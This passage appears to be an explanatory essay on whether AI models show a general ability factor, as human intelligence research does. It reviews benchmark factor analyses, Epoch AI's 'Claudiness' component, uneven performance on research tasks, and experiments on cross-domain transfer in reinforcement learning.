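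Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway's process overlap theory is a more recent version of Thomson's idea. *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable* explains that the theory drops his assumption that tests use all the units equally. In this theory, a few general processes, such as those controlling attention, contribute to most tests, while many specific ones contribute to only a few. This resembles the compromise in which a mind has a modest number of general mechanisms and many specialised supports.

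All these theories concern differences between people, so they can easily leave out what people have in common. Every car has wheels and none could move without them, but having wheels explains none of the difference in speed between cars. If everyone inherits the same short learning method, or the same hundred special modules, neither will cause differences in test scores. The general factor in people is therefore very weak evidence about how long a description the human learner needs.

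### Do AI models have a general factor?

Researchers have repeated these analyses with AI models in place of people and benchmarks (standard tests) in place of intelligence tests. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues, 2026) tests every model on the same very wide range of tasks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) uses fewer tasks but more models. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) tries to separate a model's ability from its size. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* also examines what remains after removing the general factor. An older study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023), serves as a comparison.

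| Study | Models | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Three factors instead of one |
| Krumdick and colleagues | 65 | 163 | One factor with almost 70% of the variance |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | One factor with 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | First component with 90%, or 77% after allowing for release dates |
| Kearns | A large sample from a public leaderboard | 19 | Largest factor with 72% of what the tests share |
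| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Up to 39 | First component with about half |

The percentages come from different methods, so their exact order means little. Kearns found two large factors instead of one after putting the same scores on a different scale. But most of the percentages are higher than the usual figure for people, and the general factor predicts new results well. Krumdick's system used a model's answers to 16 well-chosen questions to predict the model's scores on 112 other tasks, with an average error of less than 7 percentage points. The system used several specific abilities as well as the general one, and did better than a version with only one ability.

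Part of the reason is that AI models vary in size far more than human brains do. One language model can easily have a thousand times as many weights as another. When Kearns allowed for size, the average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Newer models are also better at nearly everything. In Krakauer's data, average scores rose by 9 to 34 points a year, depending on the test.

The effect of network size is evidence in the debate about simple learners, as well as something to control for. If making a network larger improves it at law, chemistry and programming alike, then one general method is working in all those fields. But it doesn't follow that the network has one general ability. Michaud and colleagues theorize that a larger network has learned more separate skills, which would make all its scores rise together, much as in Thomson's model.

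Companies also train their models for every popular test. Suppose three companies spend $10 million, $20 million and $40 million on training data, each split evenly between coding and mathematics. Even if training on coding doesn't improve mathematics, the company with the best coding model will also have the best mathematics model. Epoch AI calls this the "contingent" explanation of the general factor, in which developers have to work on each ability separately and do so because customers want them all. In the "deep" explanation, one underlying ability improves everything.

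Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks of the same kind, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks of different kinds. This small gap could mean that models have one general ability, but it could also result from companies spending money to improve many separate abilities at once.

The second component in Epoch's data slightly favours the contingent explanation. Models that score high on it are good at carrying out tasks with software tools but worse at vision and the hardest mathematics. The top five were all versions of Claude, so Epoch named it "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and its models didn't become exceptional at mathematics as a by-product. However, the component was only borderline significant, and about a year later Claude found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Outsiders can't tell how much of that improvement came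 from work specifically on mathematics.

Krakauer thinks the general factor is getting weaker as models specialise. On four benchmarks, the first component captured 92 percent of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80 percent in the next six months and 64 percent after that. But the last group has only four models, so few that even unrelated scores would often produce a first component nearly that large.

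He also reports that once he removed the general factor, most of the correlations between benchmarks became negative, with an average of −0.24. He takes this as a sign of specialised abilities beneath the general one, but the average is mostly a result of the arithmetic. His first component weights the five tests almost equally, so each model's leftover scores have to add up to about zero, and a model that is above expectation on one test must be below it on others. With five tests, this forces the average correlation to be about −0.25, almost regardless of the data. The two correlations that stayed clearly positive are more informative. One was between competition mathematics and graduate-level science, and the other was between school arithmetic and writing short programs.

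### How uneven are the models?

A high correlation between tests doesn't mean a model is equally good at everything. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 percent at writing the code that serves models to users.

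Judging research seems harder for models than doing some kinds of it. For *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton had models pick the better proposal in 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. The best model agreed with experts 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for people. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with three newer models, two scored near chance and the third, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it. By then, OpenAI and Anthropic had both used AI to prove famous mathematical theorems.

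Random guessing on 92 pairs would usually score between 40 and 60 percent, so the best model was barely distinguishable from chance. The newer models may not be any worse. Even so, nothing in these results suggests that the models' judgement about research has improved along with their mathematics.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended ones. A likely cause is the feedback models get. A computer can check a proof at once, so a model can practise on huge numbers of problems, but it may take years to find out whether a research proposal was good. With such different feedback, even a single learning method would produce uneven abilities. Unevenness would be better evidence for the many-tools view if it remained after models received equally good feedback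 on both kinds of task.

A model's ability can also be uneven within a single task, and its weak points can differ from people's. Haznitrama and colleagues adapted a memory test in which the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and tries not to reopen boxes needlessly. On the hard picture version, people scored 0.88 out of 1 without a record of their moves and nearly 1 with one. Several models scored close to zero even with a complete record. In one case, adding a written description to the picture raised GPT-5's score from 0.63 to 0.99, although the description contained no new information. The comparison involved only 11 people and ten models, but it shows why a test that measures memory in people may measure something else in a model, such as how well it reads pictures.

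Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, think researchers should stop looking for a single thing called intelligence and measure generality directly, as average performance over a wide range of tasks. They point out that models rank differently on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, and on LMArena, where people vote for the answer they like better. But two tests can rank models differently even if a general factor explains 70 percent of the variance, and voters may also be responding to style. Still, they are right that a system can be general without having one underlying ability. For example, a robot could be good at handball, badminton and polo using three separate skills.

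### Does practice in one field help in others?

Experiments can distinguish between the deep and contingent explanations better than correlations can. Researchers train copies of one model on different subjects, then test every copy on all the subjects. If one ability underlies everything, practice in any subject should improve the rest by similar amounts. If a model has many tools that each serve several tasks, practice should help mainly with tasks that share steps with those practised. If every subject needs its own tools, practice in one subject should improve only that subject.

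The results so far fit the middle prediction best. Two 2025 studies used reinforcement learning to train language models on problems with checkable answers. *Breaking Barriers* found that gains in mathematics carried over to coding and vice versa, but neither helped with reasoning that depends on a lot of factual knowledge. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, models got better at mathematics, coding and science when trained on other subjects, but improved at logic, simulation and questions about tables mainly when trained on those same kinds of task.

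Transfer can also go in only one direction. *When Domains Interact* (2026) reports that training a small model in any of four subjects improved its mathematics, but training in other subjects hardly changed its scores on logic and puzzles. A single general ability wouldn't easily explain this asymmetry. It would make sense if mathematics problems use many steps that are also common in other subjects, while logic puzzles depend on a few that are rare in them.

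Goldfeder and colleagues warn that practice in one subject can even harm performance in another. In *Can One Domain Help Others* (2025), training on mathematics raised a model's average score on puzzles from 9 to as much as 24 but made it worse at coding. But *Breaking Barriers* found that training on mathematics helped coding, and *When Domains Interact* found that it had little effect on puzzles. The studies used different models, problems and tests, so we can't yet say which subjects help each other in general.

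The strongest evidence for broad transfer comes from *REASONING GYM* (2025), which trained models on one category of problem and tested them on categories they hadn't practised. Training on games improved performance on algebra by 21.8 percent and on tasks labelled "cognition" by 13.1 percent. The paper suggests that games teach models to satisfy several constraints at once, which is also useful in algebra.

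But a better score in a new subject doesn't always mean the model learned anything new, since reinforcement learning may only make existing abilities more reliable. In 2025 Rulin Shao and colleagues rewarded a Qwen mathematics model at random, and its score on a standard test still rose by about 21 points, compared with 29 when they rewarded correct answers. Other families of models didn't respond this way. *When Domains Interact* also used a Qwen model and the same mathematics test, so part of the apparent transfer it reports may have little to do with the subject of the training.

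*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning* supports this interpretation. It attributes the larger benefits in mathematics, coding and science to models seeing more of these subjects in their first stage of training. Practice in other subjects also raised scores on easier mathematics and coding tests much more than on harder ones. We would expect both results if the practice mostly drew out knowledge the models already had.

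Limited transfer is a problem for the idea that a trained model has one general ability, but not necessarily for the simple-learner view. That view only requires the same learning method to work in each subject, given suitable practice. The logic results in these experiments support it. Practice in other subjects did little for logic, but practice in logic helped, and the researchers didn't have to add a special logic module.

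Games may be an exception. In *REASONING GYM*, models trained on games stopped improving early and remained poor at them, even while their algebra improved. If a general method keeps failing at a task despite plenty of practice, and succeeds only after engineers build in a special part, that would be good evidence for the many-tools view. *REASONING GYM* suggests instead that visual and spatial problems are hard to learn from written descriptions. Giving the same model pictures of the games would be one way to find out whether it needs a special part or only better input.
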